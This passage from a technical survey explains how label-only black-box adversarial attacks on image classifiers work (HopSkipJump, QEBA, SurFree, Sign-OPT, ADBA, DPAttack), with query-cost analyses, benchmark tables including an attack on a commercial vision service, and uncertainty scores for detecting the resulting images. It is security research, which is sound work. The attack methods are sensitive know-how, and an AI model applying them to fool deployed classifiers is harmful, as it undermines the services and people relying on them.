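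An attacker can do better only by knowing something about the normal in advance. Li and colleagues drew their offsets from a smaller space with a sixteenth of the dimensions, and the gradient's projection onto that space had half the gradient's length. They reported a resulting cosine of about 0.06, although their own formula gives about 0.04. Both values are at least twice the 0.02 expected from sampling the full space.

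### Why so weak an estimate still makes progress

A step in a direction 89 degrees from the boundary's normal is almost entirely sideways, but a sideways step does the attack little harm. Suppose the boundary is flat, its nearest point is at a distance of 1 from the original ImageNet image, and the attack's current image is at a distance of 10 from the original. A step of length 2 whose direction has a cosine of 0.02 with the normal moves the current image only 0.04 along the normal and almost 2 sideways.

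The sideways part of the step is random, so it is nearly perpendicular to the line back to the original. By Pythagoras, the distance to the original therefore grows only from 10 to 10.20. Measured along the normal, the image is now 1.04 from the original, while the boundary is still at 1. Moving the image back to the boundary divides the whole distance by 1.04, to 9.81, which is 2% closer than before the step.

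A longer step can undo this. With a step of 5 in the same direction, the distance first grows to 11.19 and then shrinks by a factor of 1.10 to 10.17, which is farther than at the start. The loss from the sideways part grows with the square of the step length, while the gain along the normal is only proportional to the step length, so a weak estimate needs short steps. HopSkipJump shortens its steps each round and also increases B with √t, which makes the estimates more accurate.

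For a flat boundary and short steps, the best step reduces the squared distance by a fraction of about

$$\cos^2 \times \left(\frac{1-r_t^2}{r_t}\right)^2 \approx \frac{2B}{\pi d}\left(\frac{1-r_t^2}{r_t}\right)^2$$

where r_t is the measure of progress from Theorem 1. The progress in a round is proportional to B, so twice as many queries buy about twice as much progress, and the size of the batch hardly affects the total cost. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed this in practice. When they multiplied HopSkipJump's usual number of offsets by factors from 1 to 5, each round achieved more, but the distance reached after a given total number of queries stayed about the same.

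The progress is also inversely proportional to d. With the same boundary geometry, an ImageNet image needs about 49 times as many queries as a CIFAR-10 image for the same progress. For example, an attacker needs 4,900 queries on ImageNet to match the cosine of 0.14 that 100 queries give on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues write that their settings lead to a "logarithmic dependence on dimension" for the number of queries, but this describes only the binary search for the boundary, not the accuracy of the direction.

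Maho and colleagues argue that the attacker should try random directions one after another and keep any improvement instead of estimating the normal, because this takes fewer queries.

### When some labels are wrong

The same image can get different labels on different queries. Some operators randomise their classifiers as a defence, for example by adding noise to each image, cropping it at random or switching off random parts of the network. A service may also pass queries to several different models.

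The averaging step tolerates randomly flipped labels quite well. If a fraction η of the labels is flipped, the useful part of the average is multiplied by 1 − 2η. At η = 5%, it shrinks by a tenth, and about 23% more queries make up for the loss.

Wrong replies do much more harm in binary search, because each reply permanently rules out half of the remaining interval. In the two-value example, the search from (12, 9) first tries the midpoint, (6, 4.5), which is misclassified. If the reply wrongly gives the original label, the search looks for the boundary between (12, 9) and (6, 4.5), where there is none. Even if every later reply is correct, the search ends next to (6, 4.5), at a distance of 7.5 instead of 5. In a real image, where the offsets are thousands of times shorter than the distance to the original, all the changed copies would then have the same true label. The opposite error, in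 which a point with the original label is reported as misclassified, can leave the attack with an image that still has its original label. If 5% of the replies are wrong, at least one of the 18 in a CIFAR-10 search is wrong 60% of the time.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues built PopSkipJump for classifiers that can return different labels for the same image. It replaces HopSkipJump's binary search with a probabilistic one. It assumes that the probability of getting the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line between the original image and the adversarial one. The curve has three unknowns: the position of its centre, its steepness and the share of random errors. The attack starts by treating every combination on a grid of values as equally likely. It then queries the point where the reply should be most informative and updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule. A surprising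 reply makes some positions less likely without ruling them out, so later replies can correct the estimate if that reply was an error.

The search stops when ten more queries would save ten or fewer in the averaging step. PopSkipJump then uses the estimated noise to calculate how many offsets it needs to match the expected cosine that HopSkipJump gets without noise. It also uses much longer offsets, because when the probability of a label changes only gradually across the boundary, copies that are very close together have nearly the same chance of each label, and telling them apart takes very many queries.

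Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared the attacks on 500 handwritten digits from MNIST, with 0%, 5% or 10% of the labels replaced at random. The table gives the median distance from the original image, as a multiple of HopSkipJump's distance without noise, followed by the median number of queries.

| Attack | No noise | 5% wrong | 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopSkipJump | 0.98; 14,270 | 1.03; 17,856 | 1.07; 17,931 |
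| HopSkipJump | 1.00; 12,844 | 3.54; 13,333 | 6.02; 13,108 |
| HopSkipJump, majority of three replies | 0.97; 38,532 | 1.23; 42,009 | 2.16; 40,813 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.75; 27,560 | 25.5; 27,561 | 26.0; 27,551 |

When 5% of the labels are wrong, the distance between the original image and HopSkipJump's adversarial image more than triples. PopSkipJump's distance hardly changes, but the attack needs about 25% more queries than it does without noise. Sending every query three times takes more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump and works less well.

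These distances make PopSkipJump look a little better than it is. Its final image can lie slightly on the wrong side of the boundary, where the original label is still more likely. For the comparison, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used their full access to the classifier to move each final image exactly onto the boundary, which an attacker could not do.

They conclude that randomised defences offer almost no extra robustness against label-only attacks. This holds for the distance the attack eventually reaches, but not for the number of queries it needs, which could reach a million at the highest noise levels they tested. Randomising the labels may therefore still help an operator who limits queries.

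## How many iterations and queries are needed, and how later attacks cut the number

HopSkipJump uses nearly all its queries to estimate directions, and each estimate takes more queries than the one before. In round t, the attack submits 100√t changed copies of the boundary point, or about 700 in the fiftieth round. Each round also uses about 26 queries for the binary search on ImageNet, or 18 on CIFAR-10, and at least one more to check the outward step. The attack ends with a final binary search.

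### From iterations to queries

After T rounds on ImageNet, the total is therefore at least

$$100\left(\sqrt{1}+\sqrt{2}+\dots+\sqrt{T}\right) + 26(T+1) + T$$

The sum of the square roots is close to ⅔T^{3/2}, so the cost rises faster than the number of rounds.

| Iterations | Queries for directions | Queries for searches and steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 838 | 161 | 999 |
| 16 | 4,447 | 458 | 4,905 |
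| 42 | 18,450 | 1,160 | 19,610 |
| 50 | 23,904 | 1,376 | 25,280 |

An attacker can run about 5 iterations with 1,000 queries, 16 with 5,000, and 42 with 20,000. With 25,000 queries, the attacker runs out during the fiftieth iteration. The shorter binary search on CIFAR-10 hardly changes these figures. Iterations 1 to 10 take about 2,500 queries in total, and iterations 41 to 50 take about 7,000.

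An iteration count is therefore a poor measure of how many queries an attack needs. Maho and colleagues criticize some papers for plotting the distance against iterations, which hides the stretches where an attack makes queries without reducing the distance.

### What HopSkipJump achieved in 2019

Chen and colleagues measured how close HopSkipJump gets to the original image for a given number of queries. On ImageNet, they attacked a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, using 100 correctly classified images from ten randomly chosen classes. They used 1,000 images from each of the smaller datasets. They also ran the Boundary Attack and another label-only attack, Opt, from the same starting images, and stopped every run at 25,000 queries.

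The table gives the median ℓ2 distance between the original and the adversarial image. The CIFAR-10 rows are for a 20-layer ResNet.

| Dataset and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | Opt | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| ImageNet, targeted | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |
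| | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | Opt | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | Opt | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | HopSkipJump | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| | Boundary Attack | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
| | Opt | 8.21 | 4.76 | 1.06 |

In all four settings, HopSkipJump got closer with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000.

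The untargeted distances on ImageNet convert to a typical change per pixel value of about 6.4 steps out of 255 after 1,000 queries, 1.5 after 5,000 and 0.55 after 20,000. On CIFAR-10 they convert to 2.6, 1.0 and 0.6. The change after 1,000 queries is much greater for ImageNet's larger images, as the weaker direction estimates in high dimensions would suggest, but by 20,000 queries it is about the same for both datasets.

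The attack had not converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries, but it converged sooner on the small handwritten digits of MNIST. Chen and colleagues suspect that the number of queries needed depends on the input dimension and on how smooth the decision boundary is.

Targeted attacks needed many more queries. On ImageNet, they still left a typical change of about 7 steps per value after 20,000 queries, more than untargeted attacks left after 1,000. Chen and colleagues estimated that producing a targeted image that looks unchanged to a person takes 10,000 to 20,000 queries on ImageNet and 1,000 to 2,000 on CIFAR-10.

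The HopSkipJump paper also compares its attack with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which has access to the whole model. On CIFAR-10, targeted HopSkipJump matched Carlini–Wagner's average distance of 0.33 after 5,000 to 10,000 queries. On ImageNet, the Carlini–Wagner average was for targeted attacks, which are harder than untargeted ones. Untargeted HopSkipJump matched that average after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but the targeted version did not match it within 25,000.

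In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the ℓ∞ version of HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 0.057 after 1,000 queries, 0.017 after 5,000 and 0.007 after 20,000. A distance of 0.007 means that no pixel value changed by more than about 2 on the 0–255 scale.

These results were a large advance in 2019, but several later attacks reach similar distances with far fewer queries. Researchers now use HopSkipJump mainly as a baseline for newer methods.

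### Searching a smaller space

QEBA, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps HopSkipJump's loop and changes only where it draws the random offsets from. HopSkipJump changes every pixel value independently, so its offsets look like fine-grained noise. A classifier's gradient tends to be similar at neighbouring pixels, so most of this noise aligns poorly with the gradient.

Li and colleagues tried three kinds of smoother offset:

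- Random values on a coarse grid, which the attack stretches to the size of the image so that neighbouring pixels change together.
- Random mixtures of broad wave patterns, leaving out the fine ones. The attack builds them with the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG files also use.
- Mixtures of the patterns that occur most often in the gradients of other networks, which the attacker must have access to.

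Smoother offsets help only if the smaller space contains enough of the gradient. If the space has n of the image's d dimensions, and the part of the gradient inside it has a fraction ρ of the gradient's full length, the cosine between the estimate and the true direction changes by a factor of

$$\rho\sqrt{d/n}$$

A randomly chosen sixteenth of the dimensions would typically capture a quarter of the gradient's length, making the factor 1, which means no gain. Li and colleagues captured half the length, which doubles the cosine. Because progress grows with the square of the cosine, this should cut the number of queries to about a quarter.

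Later measurements roughly agree. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 existing attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. Against Inception-v4, a convolutional network, QEBA reached a mean ℓ2 distance of 16.5 after 2,000 queries, while HopSkipJump was still at 17.9 after 6,000. The saving was smaller against a Swin Transformer, a newer design, where QEBA reached 31.1 after 2,000 queries and HopSkipJump got below that distance before 4,000. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of attacks, also reports that all three versions of QEBA clearly outperform HopSkipJump.

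Restricting the offsets can rule out the nearest adversarial image, which may need fine detail that the smaller space lacks. Maho and colleagues expect such attacks to converge faster but to a larger final distance. In their tests of a different attack, the mean distance after 1,000 queries was 17.2 with unrestricted random directions, 15.4 with directions built from half of a picture's wave patterns, and 21.2 with directions built from a quarter of them.

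The choice of patterns mattered more than their number. When Maho and colleagues applied the cosine transform to blocks of 8 × 8 pixels instead of the whole picture, a quarter of the patterns was enough to reduce the distance to 9.9.

### Using the geometry of the boundary

SurFree (Maho et al., 2021) tries random directions one at a time instead of estimating the normal, and uses geometry to find the best point it can along each.

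The original image, the current boundary point and the random direction define a plane. If the boundary is flat, it crosses this plane in a straight line through the current point. The best point on that line is the one closest to the original, where a perpendicular from the original meets the line. The attacker doesn't know the line's angle, but by Thales's theorem the best point always lies on the circle whose diameter runs from the original to the current boundary point.

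In the two-value example, the original is at (0, 0), the boundary is the line at height 3, and the current point is (4, 3), at a distance of 5 from the original. The circle is centred at (2, 1.5) with a radius of 2.5. Turning by 30 degrees from the current point, as seen from the original, leads to (1.70, 3.98) on the circle. This point is above the line, so it is misclassified, and it is only 4.33 from the original. Larger angles bring the attack closer, until the circle crosses the boundary at (0, 3), the nearest boundary point.

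SurFree tries up to six angles for each direction, starting at 30 degrees one way and then the other, and moving to smaller angles if those fail. When an angle gives a misclassified point, a binary search of at most ten steps refines it. If all six angles fail, the attack drops the direction and starts the next one at a slightly smaller angle. It also keeps each new direction perpendicular to the last 100 to avoid repeating earlier searches.

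In an image with only two pixel values, a single plane contains the boundary's normal, but in a real image a random plane contains only a small component of it, so the best angle and the gain are usually small. SurFree makes up for this by trying many planes, and it can get closer to the original image after a handful of queries, while HopSkipJump is still collecting its first hundred labels.

Maho and colleagues tested it on 350 ImageNet images with a ResNet-18 and gave all attacks the same starting points. The success rates below are for an ℓ2 distance of at most 10, a typical change of 6.6 steps per value:

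| Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 13% | 23% | 40% |
| QEBA | 32% | 46% | 69% |
| SurFree | 44% | 57% | 73% |

SurFree's lead over QEBA shrank as the query budget grew, and QEBA was ahead by the time the budget reached about 3,750 queries. After 10,000 queries, the mean distances were 2.09 for QEBA, 2.72 for SurFree and 3.48 for a version of HopSkipJump that started with batches of 10 instead of 100.

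Xu and colleagues got weaker results for SurFree. Against Inception-v4, its mean distance was smaller than HopSkipJump's after 2,000 queries, about the same after 4,000, and larger after 10,000 (13.8 against 11.7). But they list SurFree as running without a reduced space, which Maho and colleagues had designed it to use. When Maho and colleagues removed the reduced space in their own tests, the mean distance after 1,000 queries rose from 10.2 to 17.2.

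Other attacks also do not estimate directions. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark for black-box attacks, describes one called the Triangle Attack, which does not have to stay on the decision boundary from one round to the next.

### Searching over rays

A third group of attacks describes the problem differently. Instead of moving an image around, the attacker chooses a direction θ from the original image and asks how far along that ray the label changes. This distance is

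$$g(\theta) = \min\left\{\lambda > 0 : \text{the classifier mislabels } x^* + \lambda\,\theta/\|\theta\|\right\}$$

and the attacker looks for the θ with the smallest g. Every choice of θ that leads to a wrong label gives a valid adversarial image, so there is no longer a constraint to satisfy. The function g also tends to change smoothly with θ, although each reply from the classifier is only a label.

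Opt, the third attack in the 2019 comparison, minimises g by changing θ slightly in random directions and measuring how much g changes. Each measurement needs a binary search, which takes tens of queries. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) puts the total at around 20,000 queries for a single image.

Sign-OPT checks only whether g, the distance to the boundary, goes up or down along a new ray, which takes one query. It submits the image at the current distance along that ray. If the classifier mislabels the image, the boundary on the new ray must be nearer.

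The moves in the Boundary Attack example show how this works. From (4, 3), at a distance of 5, one sideways move led to (3.68, 3.38), which was misclassified, and the ray through that point meets the boundary sooner, at a distance of 4.44. The opposite move led to (4.28, 2.59), which had the original label, and the ray through that point meets the boundary later, at 5.79. Unlike the Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT uses both replies. It adds up the random changes, giving each a plus or minus sign according to the label, much as HopSkipJump does, and then moves θ in the direction that should reduce g.

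Cheng and colleagues report that Sign-OPT needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries than earlier attacks. HopSkipJump, which appeared at about the same time, was slightly faster at first, but Sign-OPT caught up and ended slightly closer to the original image. Cheng and colleagues also tried a more elaborate way of combining the labels, which looked for a direction consistent with all of them, but it performed about the same.

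HopSkipJump's convergence proof is of limited practical use for large images. Part of the error bound is proportional to d/√Q, where d is the image's dimension and Q is the number of random changes per round. To keep this part constant, Q would have to grow with the square of d, but the attack typically uses about 200 changes per round.

ARS-OPT, which Xu and colleagues published in December 2025, adds momentum to the search over rays. It keeps a running record of past updates and uses it to choose a point slightly ahead in the direction of the search, where it estimates the next change. The idea comes from Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a standard optimisation method. Xu and colleagues prove that after T rounds the gap to the best possible distance shrinks in proportion to 1/T², compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof covers an idealised version of the attack and assumes that g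 is convex, and so has no poor local minima. Real decision boundaries do not guarantee this.

One version of the attack, ARS-OPT-S, draws its random changes from a space of 9,408 dimensions. Another, PARS-OPT, also uses gradients from surrogates, which are other networks that the attacker runs locally. The table shows the mean ℓ2 distances that Xu and colleagues measured after 2,000 and 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks, and after 20,000 for targeted attacks.

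| Attack | Inception-v4: 2,000 | 10,000 | Targeted, 20,000 | Swin: 2,000 | 10,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.5 | 11.7 | 19.5 | 45.9 | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.2 | 8.8 | 16.3 | 53.4 | 9.9 | 20.0 |
| QEBA | 16.5 | 3.7 | 9.3 | 31.1 | 7.0 | 8.9 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.6 | 9.3 | 12.7 | 41.9 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 25.0 | 3.9 | 7.4 | 23.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 9.9 | 3.1 | 12.3 | 12.7 | 3.2 | 6.9 |

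The distances for the two networks are not directly comparable because Inception-v4 takes larger images (299 × 299 pixels). They are also not comparable with the 2019 medians because they are means, which a few difficult images can raise considerably.

Momentum helps less than the choice of search space. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, plain ARS-OPT did slightly worse than Sign-OPT after 10,000 queries. QEBA, by then five years old, beat both by a wide margin and was slightly ahead of ARS-OPT-S. But ARS-OPT-S had the smallest distances on the Swin Transformer and in targeted attacks.

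Surrogates help most when queries are scarce. With two surrogates, an untargeted attack on Inception-v4 got closer to the original image in 2,000 queries than ARS-OPT-S did in 4,000. However, an attacker with surrogates is stronger than one who has only labels, and the benefit depends on how closely the surrogates resemble the target.

Xu and colleagues also attacked CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions. They counted an untargeted attack as successful if the typical change per value was at most about 8 steps. Within 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT succeeded on 19% of the images, ARS-OPT on 31% and PARS-OPT with two surrogates on 79%.

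*GuidedRay*, from September 2026, lets the attacker use several reference pictures of the target class instead of one, to make a targeted attack less dependent on its starting image.

### Comparing directions without finding the boundary

An attacker who limits the ℓ∞ distance has far fewer directions to consider. The most effective changes usually move every value by the full amount allowed, so the attacker only has to decide whether each value goes up or down. A direction is then a list of d plus and minus signs.

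RayS, an attack from 2020, starts with all the signs positive. It flips the signs in one half of the list, keeps the flip if this brings the boundary closer, and then does the same with the other half. It then repeats this with quarters, eighths and smaller blocks. It measures the distance to the boundary with a binary search, which takes about ten queries for an accuracy of 0.001.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues noticed in *ADBA* (AAAI 2025) that the attack only needs to know which of two directions is better, not these distances. Their attack, also called ADBA, changes the image by the same amount in each direction. If only one of the two resulting images is misclassified, the boundary is nearer in that image's direction.

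Suppose the best direction so far works with a change of 0.40, and two new candidates reach the boundary at 0.21 and 0.34. ADBA first tests both at 0.40, and both images are misclassified. At 0.20, neither image is misclassified. At 0.30, only the first is, so ADBA chooses the first direction after six queries. Two binary searches would have taken about twenty. ADBA records 0.30 as the new size of change, although 0.21 would have been enough.

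A second version, ADBA-md, sets each test size to the median of the likely boundary distances. Each candidate then has an even chance of being misclassified, so the two replies differ half the time. On average, the attack needs two tests of two queries each, or four queries per comparison. This calculation assumes the two distances are independent, but the measured average on a ResNet-50 was close, at 3.5 queries.

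Wang and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 (almost 13 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale) and up to 10,000 queries per image. On the ResNet-50, ADBA-md succeeded on 99.5% of the images, with a median of 273 queries for the successful attacks. RayS succeeded on 98.8%, with a median of 721. Results were similar on the other five networks, where ADBA-md succeeded on at least 99.7% of the images.

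In the same tests, HopSkipJump reached only 12.7% on the ResNet-50, which is hard to believe. When Chen and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-50, half of the images were within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so at least half were within 0.05. Different settings or starting images may explain some of the gap. The comparison with RayS is more informative, because both attacks search the same set of directions and nearly always succeed.

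### Starting from the image's own patterns

RayS and ADBA both start with all signs positive, which brightens the whole picture. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (January 2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues looked for a better start that needs no queries.

DPAttack is based on the finding that classifiers tend to be most sensitive to changes in the wave patterns that vary most within ordinary pictures, which are mainly the broad ones. It measures how strongly each pattern varies across the original image and generates random noise with the same mix of patterns. The signs of this noise give the starting direction.

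On a ResNet-50, the median ℓ∞ distance to the boundary in this direction was 0.069, compared with 0.339 for ADBA's starting direction and 0.318 for uniform random noise. With a limit of 0.05, the attack needs to improve the direction only slightly for many images, and not at all for some.

DPAttack then flips signs much as ADBA does, but groups the values differently. The starting direction contains long runs of neighbouring values with the same sign. RayS and ADBA cut their lists into equal blocks, which can split these runs. DPAttack treats each run as a unit, so on ImageNet it works with about 6,000 to 20,000 units instead of 150,528 separate values.

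Liu and colleagues compared the attacks on the same ResNet-50, using 200 images and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. The table gives the share of images on which each attack succeeded within the query limit.

| Attack | 50 queries | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.0% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 70.5% | 89.5% | 97.5% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% | 99.0% |
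| DPAttack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

DPAttack's advantage is largest with very few queries. Most of the difference is gone by 1,000 queries, and a gap of two or three percentage points could be chance with only 200 images. The version in the table uses about 15 queries per image to choose its block size. A version with a fixed block size succeeded on 37% of images within ten queries, but Liu and colleagues chose that size because it had the best average success rate in the tests, so the figure is somewhat inflated.

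HopSkipJump's results are again suspiciously poor, and they barely improve between 500 and 3,000 queries. Chen and colleagues' own figures give a fairer estimate of the progress since 2019. They reported a median of 0.057 after 1,000 queries, so HopSkipJump had brought slightly fewer than half of the images within 0.05. DPAttack did this for 55% of its images with 50 queries. Both groups attacked a ResNet-50, though with different images, so the number of queries needed for a typical image has fallen by a factor of roughly 20.

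The reduction in queries depends on the classifier. Against an ImageNet network trained partly on adversarial examples, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of images within 1,000 queries, and ADBA on 45%. Against a large CLIP model, DPAttack succeeded on 78.5% of images with 1,000 queries and 98% with 15,000. Commercial services were easier to attack. On Google's Cloud Vision, DPAttack succeeded on all the test images at a perturbation limit of 0.05, using an average of 19 queries.

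### What a small budget does to the finished image

All of these attacks can stop early, but the finished image then differs more from the original. HopSkipJump's median change on ImageNet was almost 12 times as large after 1,000 queries as after 20,000. Maho and colleagues found that after 500 queries, only 56% of HopSkipJump's images were within an ℓ2 distance of 30 from the original, where a distance of 30 means a typical change of about 20 steps per value. A person can often see a change of that size, particularly in smooth areas such as sky.

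The median also hides large differences between pictures. Maho and colleagues show three that they call easy, medium and difficult to attack. For a chickadee, SurFree reached a distance of 2.6 after 100 queries and 0.9 after 1,000. For a king penguin, the distances were 14.9 and 5.4, and for a warthog 21.9 and 13.5. After 1,000 queries, the warthog had changed 15 times as much as the chickadee. With QEBA, the warthog's distance was 58.3 after 100 queries, a typical change of 38 steps per value.

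Attacks with an ℓ∞ limit save queries partly by accepting a larger change. ADBA and DPAttack stop as soon as the change is within the limit, and they move almost every value by the same amount. At a limit of 0.05, each value can move by nearly 13 steps, and the ℓ2 distance can reach about 19, which is about 23 times HopSkipJump's median after 20,000 queries. A success rate at that limit measures how often the attack stayed within it, not how much smaller the change could have been.

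Even with few queries, HopSkipJump's final binary search leaves the image almost exactly on the decision boundary. ADBA has no final search, so it can stop with an image well inside the wrong class. In the example with the two candidates, it kept a change of 0.30 when the boundary was at 0.21, and it would have stopped there if the limit had been 0.30.

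## What uncertainty scores show at the decision boundary

Several uncertainty scores can be computed from a classifier's probabilities, and they can disagree about the same image. An image exactly on the decision boundary can look highly uncertain by one score and ordinary by another.

### Scores from one list of probabilities

A classifier with C classes gives an image the probabilities p_1 to p_C, of which p_(1) is the largest and p_(2) the second largest. Three uncertainty scores use only these probabilities.

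The maximum probability, p_(1), is the score Hendrycks and Gimpel used to find a classifier's mistakes. A detector flags an image when this score is low.

The top-two margin is the lead of the first class over the second:

$$M = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$$

M is closely related to S, the margin HopSkipJump uses. S compares the wrong class with the original class, but a detector has no access to the original class, so M compares the two leading classes instead. When S is zero, M is zero too.

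Predictive entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all the classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \ln p_c$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln C, when all C classes are equally likely. For probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, the maximum probability is 0.66, the top-two margin is 0.42 and the entropy is 0.85 nats.

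Zhou and colleagues also use "uncertainty" to mean the spread of a network's internal features across a batch of images, and how much those features vary when small random noise changes an image. Neither quantity uses the class probabilities.

### A tie between two classes

A classifier gives its top two classes nearly equal probabilities on a fully converged HopSkipJump image, so the top-two margin is close to zero. The table compares two such images with two clean ones. The probabilities are invented, and the scores are calculated from them using the formulas.

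| Image and its probabilities | Maximum probability | Top-two margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and clear: 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.11 |
| Clean but ambiguous: 0.6 and four times 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.23 |
| Finished image: 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Finished image: 0.3, 0.3 and four times 0.1 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.64 |

A detector that flags margins below 0.1 catches both finished images and neither clean one. An entropy detector cannot do this, because its threshold has to be above 1.23 to avoid flagging the ambiguous clean image, and it then misses the finished image with two classes at 0.5. Entropy also counts the small probabilities of the other classes, and the ambiguous clean image has more of those.

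When an image's two leading classes are tied, its entropy is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. It equals ln 2 when each of the two classes has a probability of 0.5, and any probability that goes to other classes raises it.

This minimum is 10% of the maximum entropy for a classifier with 1,000 classes and 30% for one with 10. How well an entropy detector separates tied images from clean ones depends on how many clean images have an entropy above 0.69, so the low percentage for ImageNet doesn't mean the detector will miss tied images. If one in a thousand clean images is above 0.69, the detector can catch every tied image at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

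The number of classes affects how much the entropies of clean images and boundary images overlap. With only two classes, no clean image can have a higher entropy than a tie. With more classes, it can. If a clean image's class has a probability of 0.9 and the remaining 0.1 is spread evenly over the other classes, its entropy is 0.54 nats with 10 classes, which is below that of any tie. With 1,000 classes it is 1.02 nats, which is above the 0.69 nats of a tie between two classes that share all the probability. This is an extreme case, because real classifiers rarely spread the remainder so evenly.

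Clean images can also have small margins. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) estimated how far clean images lie from the boundary, using an attack that has full access to the model and looks for very small changes. On three datasets of small images, misclassified images were on average much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. Some of a margin detector's false alarms will therefore be on images that the classifier mislabelled anyway, and an operator may not mind those.

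Researchers have also found that the decision boundary moves closer to both training and test images during training. Clean images are normally near the boundary. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump's median distance of 0.13 after 20,000 queries means that at least half of the attacked images started within that distance of a boundary. The classifier may still assign a probability of 0.99 to its predicted class for the clean versions of those images, because its probabilities can change a lot over that distance. A margin detector can work only because the attack's finished images lie on the boundary, while clean images are only near it.

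### Ambiguity and disagreement

Predicted probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 can arise in two ways. The image may be ambiguous, like a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7, so any good model would give both classes similar probabilities. This is often called aleatoric uncertainty. In the other case, often called epistemic uncertainty, the training data may not determine the answer, so equally good models give different answers with high confidence, and their predictions average to 0.5 for each class. Predictive entropy doesn't distinguish between the two.

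To measure disagreement, a detector needs several versions of the model. The cheapest way to get them is dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. Engineers normally use it only during training, but a detector can leave it on and run the same image through the network K times. Each run k gives its own probabilities, and their average is

$$\bar p_c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_c^{(k)}$$

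Two scores use the differences between runs. Dropout variance is the variance of each class's probability across the runs, averaged over the classes:

$$V = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(p_c^{(k)} - \bar p_c\right)^2$$

Mutual information is the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H\left(p^{(k)}\right)$$

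The subtracted term is the ambiguity that the versions share, so the remainder is their disagreement. The next table shows this calculation for two classes with equal average probabilities.

| What the versions give | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information | Dropout variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Half give 0.6 and 0.4, half the reverse | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
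| Half give 0.9 and 0.1, half the reverse | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Half give 1 and 0, half the reverse | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.25 |

In all four rows, the maximum probability is 0.5, the margin is zero and the entropy is 0.69. Mutual information covers its whole possible range, from zero to the full entropy.

*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) showed that dropout variance is, up to a constant factor, the first term of a series expansion of mutual information. This may explain why the variance worked for earlier researchers, who had used it without much justification. Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, so an image with low entropy also has low mutual information. For a single network without dropout, mutual information is always zero.

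### Which kind of tie does the attack find?

HopSkipJump finds an image for which the network answering its queries gives the two leading classes equal raw scores. Suppose this network is fixed, and the operator's detector creates versions of it by switching on dropout. Each dropout run then shifts the difference between the two scores. Shifts of about 0.4 in either direction give the second row of the table, with a mutual information of 0.02, and shifts of 2.2 give the third row, with 0.37.

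The dropout versions share the attacked network's weights, and the attack never queries them, so nothing in its procedure makes their predictions diverge. They are therefore more likely to all give both classes a probability near 0.5 than to split between confident predictions of one class and confident predictions of the other, at least when dropout is mild or affects only the last layers. This is an inference from how the attack works, not an experimental result.

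An image tied between two classes may have low mutual information that is still higher than that of most clean images, because a small change in the raw scores affects the probabilities most at a tie. If the leading class is ahead by 7, shifts of 2.2 produce a mutual information of only about 0.003. A mutual-information detector could therefore catch a tied image if nearly all clean images are clear-cut, but it will have trouble separating one from clean images that are ambiguous.

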